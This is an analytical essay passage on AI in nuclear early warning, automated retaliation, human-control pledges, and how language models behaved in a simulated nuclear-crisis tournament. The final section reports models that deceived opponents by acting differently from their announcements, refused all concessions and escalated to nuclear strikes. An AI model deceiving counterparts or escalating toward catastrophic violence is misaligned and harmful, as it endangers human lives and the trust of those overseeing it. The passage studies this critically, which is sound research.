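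Suppose AI saved two minutes on the assessment, one on connecting the advisers and one on sending the order. The president would then have 11 minutes to decide instead of seven. But the United States looks for confirmation from a second kind of sensor, radar, and software cannot bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner. If the radars confirmed the attack at minute 15, the president would have three minutes left after that instead of two. The other three extra minutes would come before confirmation, when the president could gather advisers but would not yet know much more about the attack.

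### Submarine missiles and hypersonic gliders

A missile from a nearby submarine leaves much less time. Li assumed a 14-minute flight for a range of 4,000 km, and a missile from a closer submarine would arrive sooner. On Blair's timings, the first silo launch comes five minutes after the president's order, so with a 14-minute flight the president would have to give the order by minute 9, just as the briefing began. If AI saved four minutes, as in the example above, the president would have about three minutes after the briefing. Launching the whole salvo would take another five minutes, so the president would still have to give the order before the briefing for all the missiles to get away.

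Launch on warning is therefore hardly practical against a nearby submarine, with or without AI. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership, who would give the launch order, the most worrying case for decision time. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection, so there might be no warning at all. Hays says the closure of radars in Texas and Georgia has left the United States more exposed to missiles from the south.

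A hypersonic glider rides a rocket to high altitude, separates, and glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, turning as it goes. Over intercontinental distances it is no faster than an ordinary warhead, which travels through space with no air to slow it, but the glider flies lower. A radar near the target could detect a warhead at an altitude of 1,000 km from about 3,400 km away, but the Earth's curvature would hide a glider at 50 km until it was about 800 km away. At 5 km per second, the glider would cover that distance in under three minutes.

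Satellites would still detect the rocket in the first minute, so the president would get the first alert as early as for any other missile. On a 30-minute flight, however, radar confirmation might not come until minute 27, ten minutes after Blair's deadline for the order. A radar further forward would help if the glider passed near it. Because the glider can turn, its target would also be uncertain.

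The United States is putting satellites into lower orbits to follow gliders after their rockets burn out. AI could help by combining faint, scattered observations into a single track. But these satellites detect heat, like the existing ones, so they would not by themselves provide a second, physically different kind of sensor.

### Does AI compress decision time?

The usual argument is that AI speeds up weapons and war, so leaders fear losing their nuclear forces before they can decide whether to use them, and respond by adopting launch on warning or authorising commanders in advance to launch. Each step is plausible for some countries and weak for others.

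The time pressure is much older than modern AI. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), suggests that a "fire on warning doctrine" was the best military answer to Soviet submarine-launched missiles. A 1975 RAND report calculated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitudes about seven minutes after a presidential decision. Launch on warning entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. AI adds to the pressure mainly by speeding up conventional war and making hidden forces easier to find, not by shortening ballistic missile flight times.

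Leaders' fear of losing their nuclear forces depends on what those forces are. The United States has 400 warheads in silos and about 970 on submarines. If eight of the twelve submarines that normally carry those warheads were at sea, about 650 warheads would survive even if every silo were destroyed. Chambers and colleagues conclude that the pressure to fire early would be high only in a massive attack that seemed likely to succeed, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely. Russian or Chinese leaders who doubted that their submarines and mobile launchers would survive would have more reason to fire their silo-based missiles early.

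The last step also leaves out the option of riding out an attack, which means waiting until the warheads have landed and retaliating with what is left. In the American example, the United States would lose 400 warheads by waiting through a real attack and have 650 left. Launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Launching early would make sense only if a president valued those 400 extra warheads very highly or was almost certain that the attack was real.

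According to Chambers and colleagues, successive American administrations have kept the option to launch on warning, but their policy has been not to rely on it. Hays says the government is deliberately unclear about whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions, or after the whole attack. Chambers and colleagues want the United States to keep the option because an attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less to gain. They also point out that a president who doubts that the command system will survive may feel pressure to act even if the submarines are safe.

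Other analysts expect AI to give decision-makers more time. Hays thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so allow longer discussions among more people. Messmer's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand its risks better. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who worry about AI in nuclear command also see stabilising effects from better early warning.

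The largest gains in warning time would probably come before any launch. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of preparations for an attack, which officials watched for daily during the Cold War and have since neglected. If software detected unusual activity at missile bases six hours before a launch, leaders would have far more time than the four minutes in the earlier example. But the same activity could also mean that the other side was dispersing its weapons out of fear, and a government that mistook this for preparation to attack might strike first.

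Governments may also use the time they save to respond sooner. Hays warns against measuring success by speed, because a faster process may skip the sensors needed to confirm the first warning. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

### What an alert is worth

An alert from a very accurate system can still be almost certainly false. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any given day, or about one every 27 years. If a is the chance of an attack that day before anyone has seen an alert, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alert is real:

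0.99a / (0.99a + 0.0001(1 − a)).

On an ordinary day, the probability of an attack before any alert, a, might be one in a million. An alert then has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. If a crisis has raised a to 1 percent, the same alert from the same sensors is about 99 percent likely to be real.

Leaders have to guess a. If they think a crisis has raised it to 1 percent when it is really one in 10,000, they will be 99 percent sure of an attack after an alert when they should be about 50 percent sure. Jamming, cyber attacks or damage from conventional fighting may also make the sensors less reliable in a crisis. If the daily chance of a false alarm rose to 1 percent, an alert would be only 50 percent likely to be real even when a was 1 percent.

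A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. On an ordinary day, an attack reported by one sensor with these error rates has a 1 percent chance of being real. If the second sensor also reports it, the chance rises to 99 percent. During the crisis, the chance is already 99 percent after the first sensor's report, but it falls to 50 percent if the second sensor then detects nothing.

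AI could help by reducing false alarms. Cutting them to one in 100,000 would make an ordinary day's alert about 9 percent likely to be real, and there would be a tenth as many alerts. But AI could also make the second sensor a weaker check on the first. Suppose the same software interprets data from both, and whenever it wrongly finds an attack in one set, it has a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding it in the other. At the original false-alarm rate, agreement between the two sensors on an ordinary day would then mean only a 9 percent chance of a real attack, instead of 99 percent.

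In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and different training data, just as it requires two kinds of sensor. This would help, although two systems trained on similar simulations might still share some mistakes.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

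In 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a test scenario into the American warning system, which then displayed a Soviet attack. The alarm led to a threat assessment conference but not to the missile attack conference that would have followed if officers had believed it. In 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning. Chambers and colleagues say that officials identified every past false missile warning before it led to a presidential decision on using nuclear weapons.

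In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction because the number was oddly small and the ground radars had detected nothing. He reported one, and he was right. In terms of Bayes' rule, he considered how unlikely this evidence would be if the attack were real.

AI might have helped most in 1980. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI could detect unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to broken equipment. The 1979 data would have been harder to reject on appearance because they were meant to look like an attack, so software would have had to check whether the satellites and radars were producing the same data. In 1983, software could have detected that the radars showed no missiles. It could also have flagged the small number of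 missiles in the warning as suspicious, but only if its designers had thought of that or it could reason about nuclear strategy well enough to work it out.

These cases suggest that it is dangerous to use AI to shorten the few minutes in which someone can question a warning. They don't prove that human judgement is reliable. Another officer might have passed the 1983 warning up the chain of command, and a more convincing false alarm during a worse crisis might have fooled Petrov.

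### Training on attacks that never happened

Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) explains that machine learning finds patterns in training data that let a model generalise to similar data. This makes it well suited to recognising a missile launch, because satellites have recorded many tests and, in the 1991 Gulf War, real attacks with conventional missiles. It is not well suited to recognising the start of a nuclear war. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to simulate the training data, and the simulation would reflect their own ideas of how an enemy would attack.

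Testing a warning system is just as hard. To be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 99 percent of attacks, engineers would have to test it on about 300 real attacks without a miss. To be equally confident that it raises a false alarm on fewer than one day in 10,000, they would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Simulations and recorded data can replace some of this testing, but only for mistakes that somebody thought to include. Any major software update would also weaken the evidence from earlier years.

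The accuracy figures in the Bayes example would therefore be unknown for a real system. A leader might hear that software is 99.9 percent accurate when that figure describes only its performance in past tests and simulations.

### Automation bias

Officers who check an AI's warnings may trust the AI too much, especially if it has been right for years. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to AI advice in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the aircraft was partly or wholly obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it.

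In most rounds, participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In control rounds, participants received no advice.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. If about half the advice was wrong, it would have contradicted about half of the first answers, so participants probably switched in nearly half of those cases. They were more likely to follow a well-tested adviser than one still in testing, and they followed a well-tested human most. Among advisers still in testing, they preferred the AI to the human.

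Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that a little knowledge of AI made people rely on it more. On their combined index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, the predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice rose from 20 percent at the lowest scores to a peak of 25 percent, then fell to 16 percent at the highest. People's confidence in their own skill also mattered. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

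The main results count good and bad advice together, and changing an answer on good advice is sensible, so the experiment measures reliance better than bias. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Warning officers train for years and work in teams, which should make them more careful, but they can rarely check their systems' alerts against a real attack. The most useful result for warning centres seems to be that brief familiarity with AI may be worse than either ignorance or expertise.

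Military accidents suggest that training alone does not solve the problem. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three people. Human operators were involved both times. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in the automated system and partly to an established practice of leaving it on its automatic settings.

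The wording on a screen can matter too. Scharre and Depp give the example of software that detects a missile being fuelled. An analyst who sees "fueling" may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the data may not support. Officers could check this if they were shown the raw data, but with three minutes for an assessment they might not have time.

### Faked information from third parties

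A third party could also try to start a nuclear war between two others, which strategists call catalytic nuclear war. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) argues that cyber attacks, AI and drones make this more plausible, because a state or group no longer needs a nuclear weapon to try it.

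His example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the report was false. The episode shows that a senior official can believe a crude fake, but a tweet is much less serious than a launch order, and no warning system had reported an attack.

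A third party could do more damage by combining fake news with a false alert. In the Bayes example, an alert on an ordinary day has a 1 percent chance of being real. If a forged video persuaded leaders that the chance of attack that day was one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, they would think the same alert had a 50 percent chance of being real. AI makes the video easy to produce, but the false alert is much harder because it would require hacking a warning system or imitating a launch. Chambers and colleagues count such hacking as a new risk. Johnson thinks it is probably beyond less sophisticated groups today but expects AI to make it easier. That expectation seems right, given how good AI has become at finding software flaws.

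The forger would also need to fool both kinds of sensor until the president decided. A direct call between the two governments could expose a forged video within minutes. A call would be less useful against a false missile alert, because a government that had launched an attack would also deny it.

### AI in warning systems in 2026

American warning systems have long been partly automatic. By the 1970s, the Defense Support Program satellites could distinguish missile exhaust from other heat sources without a person examining each signal. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force retired the last two in September, as it prepares to field a new generation. The new network will have more satellites in more orbits, so it will produce more data than analysts could examine unaided.

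Several American projects would apply AI to this data. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a Pentagon request in September for software that would combine data from many sensors into a constantly updated account of threats. According to the request, existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders also want AI in the command system for the planned missile shield.

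None of this shows that AI now decides whether an American nuclear warning is real. Hays wrote in January that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work, though work continues on using AI to protect nuclear networks from cyber attack. Software built for missile defence or conventional war could still influence a nuclear decision if it processes data from sensors that are also used for nuclear warning.

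Much less is publicly known about Russian and Chinese warning systems. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but a government can honour that promise and still let software prepare the warning its leader acts on. China may find it easier to include AI from the start, because it is still building its system and has less old equipment to replace. Outsiders cannot estimate how often such software would raise a false alarm, and a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could be as deadly for Americans as one in Washington.

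## Human control and automatic retaliation

A government can keep a promise that humans will control nuclear weapons and still leave those humans with almost nothing to decide. A person controls a launch only if they can prevent it and have enough time and information to judge well whether they should. A president who had the authority to stop a launch but could not tell a real attack from a false alarm would not control it.

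### Authority, vetoes and selected information

When officials say there is a "human in the loop", they usually mean that nothing fires until a person authorises it. A person who has only a veto must act to stop a launch that will otherwise go ahead. In either role, the person may see only the data and options that machines have selected, and may then be approving a choice that software has in effect already made.

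Suppose a president has three minutes to decide and a screen showing a single recommendation, to launch. In this example, with invented figures, the president decides in time 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent of those decisions are right. If the missiles need the president's authorisation, 12 percent of false alarms and 48 percent of real attacks lead to a launch. If the president has only a veto, every failure to decide in time also leads to a launch, and the figures rise to 52 and 88 percent.

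The veto makes retaliation more certain, but false alarms are much more common than attacks. In the earlier example, 99 in 100 alerts on an ordinary day were false. Over 100 such alerts, a veto would lead to about 40 more mistaken launches than authorisation would, and 0.4 additional justified launches. A state whose submarines could retaliate later would gain very little from those additional justified launches.

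The 80 percent figure is also generous, because the recommendation looks the same whether or not the attack is real. A president who has only the recommendation to rely on, and who approves nine in ten, will approve nine in ten of the false ones. Suppose instead that officers also report the radar data directly, that the data contradict 80 percent of false alarms, and that the president refuses to launch whenever they do. The president would then approve only 18 percent of the false recommendations. The president has the same legal authority in both cases, so a rule about who gives the order would not distinguish between them.

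A president knows some things that the software may not, such as whether there is a crisis, and could reason as Petrov did in 1983. But three minutes leaves little time for that, and automation bias would incline the president to trust the software. Zatsepina is most concerned about software that works as designed but still misreads the other side's signals, in which case an officer checking for malfunctions would find none.

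### Why a state might automate retaliation

An automatic system could retaliate after an attack had killed the leaders. Under the break-even formula and invented figures used earlier, if killing the leadership blocks retaliation 70 percent of the time, an attacker needs a prize worth about 440 to break even. If an automatic system would still retaliate in nine out of ten of those cases, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation falls to 7 percent, and the break-even prize rises to about 13,400. A leader who trusts the system might also be less inclined to launch on a doubtful warning.

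Automation can also make a threat more believable. Schelling compared nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car should win, provided the other driver can still steer. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this to computers. A leader may hold back from retaliating if it would be suicidal, but a computer takes the consequences into account only if someone has programmed it to.

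Suppose an adversary would gain 100 units by crossing a red line and lose 1,000 in a nuclear attack. It should cross if it thinks the chance of that attack is below 10 percent, and it might see only a 5 percent chance that a leader would carry out a threat to launch one. If it also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the leader has switched on a system that is certain to fire, the overall chance of attack rises to 24 percent and it should hold back. The leader might therefore benefit from merely claiming to have such a system.

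The weakness of this strategy is that both sides can adopt it, leaving neither able to back down. A leader who has given up the power to stop a launch also cannot correct an error, such as sensors mistaking an airliner for a bomber. An off switch would allow the leader to correct errors, but an adversary who knew about the switch could expect the leader to use it, so the threat would be about as believable as it was before automation. Horowitz notes that leaders generally try to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation.

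Some Americans, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin in War on the Rocks, have called for an automatic retaliation system to deter nuclear attacks on the United States. Supporters argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could destroy the nuclear command system before leaders had time to respond. That danger is real, but hundreds of American warheads would survive on submarines, and standing orders like the British letters of last resort could authorise their use without handing the decision to a machine.

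### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz write that once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz writes that in most accounts, the system would also launch rockets that transmitted the order to missile crews.

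People therefore still decided whether to activate Perimeter and, at the end, whether to launch. The officer in the bunker would have had the authority to launch but would have known little more than that the sensors had registered explosions and Moscow was not answering.

Waiting until sensors detect nuclear explosions is much safer than acting on a radar warning. Also requiring silence from Moscow protects against a single fault. If each sign had a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing falsely on a given day, and the two were independent, both would appear falsely on one day in a million. But a single event could cause both signs. A terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow would set off the sensors and silence the leadership, and the officer would have no obvious way to tell that the United States was not responsible.

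Horowitz says that people disagree about how Perimeter functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, nevertheless state that Moscow did deploy it, and they think it may still be active in some form. Part of the evidence comes from interviews with Soviet insiders in 1990 and 1993. Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could not frighten an adversary. This supports Schwartz and Horowitz's view that the system was defensive, meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate if its leaders were dead.

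### An experiment on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a state could use automation offensively, to make others back down. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order.

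They ran three studies in Britain:

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Same, without the sentence on who makes the final decision | Each MP read both versions, in random order |
| Estimated chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 percent in both versions |
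| Willingness to cross the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived risk of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin would decide whether to carry it out. But under either threat, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it.

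It is puzzling that automation made the MPs less willing to fight without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so were more cautious. Or they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten MPs in a sample of 117.

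The scenario favored automation more than a real crisis would, because it stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to consider whether Russia was bluffing. It would also have allies, military advisers and classified information, whereas most MPs are not nuclear experts. Schwartz and Horowitz tested only one crisis and one country's reaction. They also found that a vaguer threat was less credible than either version, so a state could gain some credibility by making its threat explicit, without automating anything.

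The study also did not test whether people would attack the automated system first. The government in the earlier example puts the chance of attack at 15 percent and would strike first above 20 percent, so adding 13 points for the risk of a mistaken launch would make it strike. Fear of accidents may encourage a target to back down, as Schwartz and Horowitz say, but it could also encourage a disarming strike.

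### Insecure states and risky automation

Horowitz argues that the states least sure of their second strike will be the ones that accept these dangers. To see why, suppose that nuclear war is equally disastrous however it starts, and that an automatic system would launch by mistake once in 1,000 years. A state that puts its yearly risk of a disarming strike at one in 10,000 would be worse off with the system, even if it deterred every attack. If the state instead put that risk at one in 100, it would be better off as long as the system deterred more than a tenth of attacks.

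Horowitz also expects the initial overconfidence described above to give way to excessive distrust after some disappointments or accidents. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. In nuclear warning, excessive distrust could lead officers to ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. Experience eventually brings people's trust into line with what the technology can do, which Horowitz calls calibration. He thinks training can speed this up, and that slightly too much distrust might be a useful safeguard in detecting missile attacks.

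This sequence seems plausible for office software or drones, which people use every day, but is less convincing for nuclear warning, where officers have no real attacks to learn from. AI is also improving so fast that a military could learn how far to trust one model just as it switches to another. Horowitz accepts that progress through the stages may not be smooth, and that some technologies skip the early hype.

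Russia looks like the best case for the thesis. It inherited Perimeter and is developing the Poseidon underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. A discussion on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* argued that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. But Russia has the world's largest stockpile and bases it in several different ways. Horowitz himself attributes its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its sense of conventional inferiority, which is different from doubt about its second strike. Inferring Russia's fears from its risky weapons and then using those fears to explain the weapons would be circular.

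**China** fits this argument less well. In 2020, when its arsenal was much smaller, China had more reason than it does now to doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, yet it stored nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers. It has since responded mainly by building more missiles. Horowitz allows for this, noting that a larger arsenal may reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI.

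**Pakistan** has a small arsenal, no missile submarines and a neighboring rival with stronger conventional forces. Horowitz suggests that it might find automation relatively tempting, but he offers no evidence that it has tried it. Pakistan keeps its warheads in storage, so it would have to mount some of them before a computer could launch them, and mounting them would increase the risk of an accident.

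North Korea probably has the strongest motive to automate retaliation, because it has the smallest arsenal, exposed launchers and a leader with reason to fear assassination. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or officers under standing orders would launch the strike. Horowitz also argues that autocrats may like automation because it leaves fewer soldiers who could disobey. But autocrats who distrust their soldiers could also distrust the engineers who would have to write and maintain the software, and so be reluctant to give it a launch decision.

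The thesis is therefore reasonable as a statement about incentives, but the evidence from these four countries does little to confirm it. They keep secret how much AI they use, and a state that feels insecure can also respond by building more missiles, hiding them better or authorizing officers in advance to launch them.

### What governments have promised

In a paper submitted in July 2022 to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review of that year made a similar commitment, which also covered decisions to stop using them. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and assessment. But neither document defines which actions are critical or how closely a person must check them,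 so an officer who glanced at a machine's summary and passed it on might be enough.

According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. It does not guarantee that person any minimum amount of time or independent evidence.

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. This is narrower than the 2022 promise because it covers only the decision itself. A president who had three minutes to decide and only one recommendation to consider would still meet its terms.

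The UN General Assembly has also passed resolutions on military AI, including one in 2025 on its use in nuclear command. These resolutions are not legally binding, so nuclear-armed states can decide whether to comply.

The newest promise is the least clear. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after their governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. In a television interview the next day, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

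These versions differ in meaning. If the agreement covers only major operations, it leaves out the small clashes that could start a war. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since a person who chose the targets a week earlier would still count as involved. China's own account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), was more general, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so the two governments would have no shared text to consult if they later disagreed about what they promised.

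China, the United States, Britain and France, which together hold about half of the world's nuclear warheads, have pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Russia, which holds most of the rest, has made no similar pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Even if it did, it might not have to give up its Perimeter retaliation system, because a human officer would still make the final decision to launch.

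Meanwhile, machines are doing more of the work that comes before a decision. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission, including the interpretation of large amounts of data. This doesn't break any of these promises as long as people still make the critical judgements, but Kimball fears that they will lose effective control anyway as operations speed up. To prevent this, a government could require that the president always be shown what each sensor reports and given the option to wait.

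## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Even if a president keeps the final say over nuclear weapons, staff officers could use language models to summarise intelligence, draft options or play the adversary in an exercise, so any bias in a model's output could influence the decision. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London says that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". Axios also reports that American forces used Claude in the January raid on Nicolás Maduro, and that Elon Musk's xAI has agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems.

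AI Frontiers objects that no leader would follow a machine's advice on nuclear war against their own judgement. It cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. This is a good reason not to expect governments to hand the launch decision to AI, but it is less reassuring about the use of AI in staff work.

### Payne's tournament

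In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 warheads and a smaller army, and the other had 347 warheads and 140 divisions.

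On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action. The action could differ from the announcement, so Payne could measure deception. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each action had a numerical value that the models could not see. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

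In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, which in this simulation meant a strike on a military target. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself, and neither side went further than saying it was considering the use of nuclear weapons. In 16 games, at least one side threatened the enemy's cities or went further. The table counts both sides of the game each model played against itself, so each model has 14 results for nuclear actions. The wins exclude those games.

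| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Threatened cities or went further | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

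Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when the stakes were low, but around the nuclear threshold, its actions went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Gemini was unpredictable at every level.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any of them took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up about 7 percent of actions. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Payne's figures for how often they did range from 14 to 25 percent, depending on which actions he counts.

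### What deadlines changed

Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if a game reached its deadline, the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between the two types of game. Without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons one of the six times it played and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them all eight times it played and won six. In a race for mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

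If deadlines had made no difference, the chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in the eight deadline games would be about 3 percent. But the deadline games also had more alarming scenarios. In one, the prompt described a situation in which whoever struck first would probably survive and success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But he reports that in earlier rounds, when he did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even in this scenario, which suggests the deadline itself mattered.

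Knowing which turn is last also removes much of the deterrent to nuclear use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a losing side values victory at 100, and that a nuclear strike would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 60 percent, an expected gain of 50. If the game continues and there is a 50 percent chance of retaliation that would inflict a loss of 1,000, the strike also carries an expected loss of 500. On the last turn the other side can no longer respond, so that expected loss disappears. However, GPT-5.2 wrote that its strike could invite retaliation, so it may not have been reasoning this way.

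Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training in which people rated its answers. He thinks this training sets a high threshold for escalation, but that enough pressure can overcome it. He acknowledges that he cannot prove this without access to OpenAI's training details.

### How far the rules explain the results

Even without a deadline, a state that gained a five-point lead won immediately, before its enemy could use its surviving weapons. The game therefore largely left out the second strike, on which deterrence depends. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the side with more territory won, however many people had died. The rules also gave threats against cities much less weight until either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more effective.

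Another problem is how Payne simulated accidents. Whenever a model took an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the game would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents could only escalate a crisis and that Payne's totals include the 46 that occurred. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, replacing GPT-5.2's choice of a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war, in the scenario where it was told to strike first.

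The 95 percent figure that made headlines is also a share of games. According to the same critique, even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions. An average game had about 31 actions. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one would be

1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96 percent.

These objections make the overall rate of nuclear use hard to interpret, but they do not explain why three models behaved so differently under the same rules, or why GPT-5.2 kept losing without using nuclear weapons in some games and used them in others.

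### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

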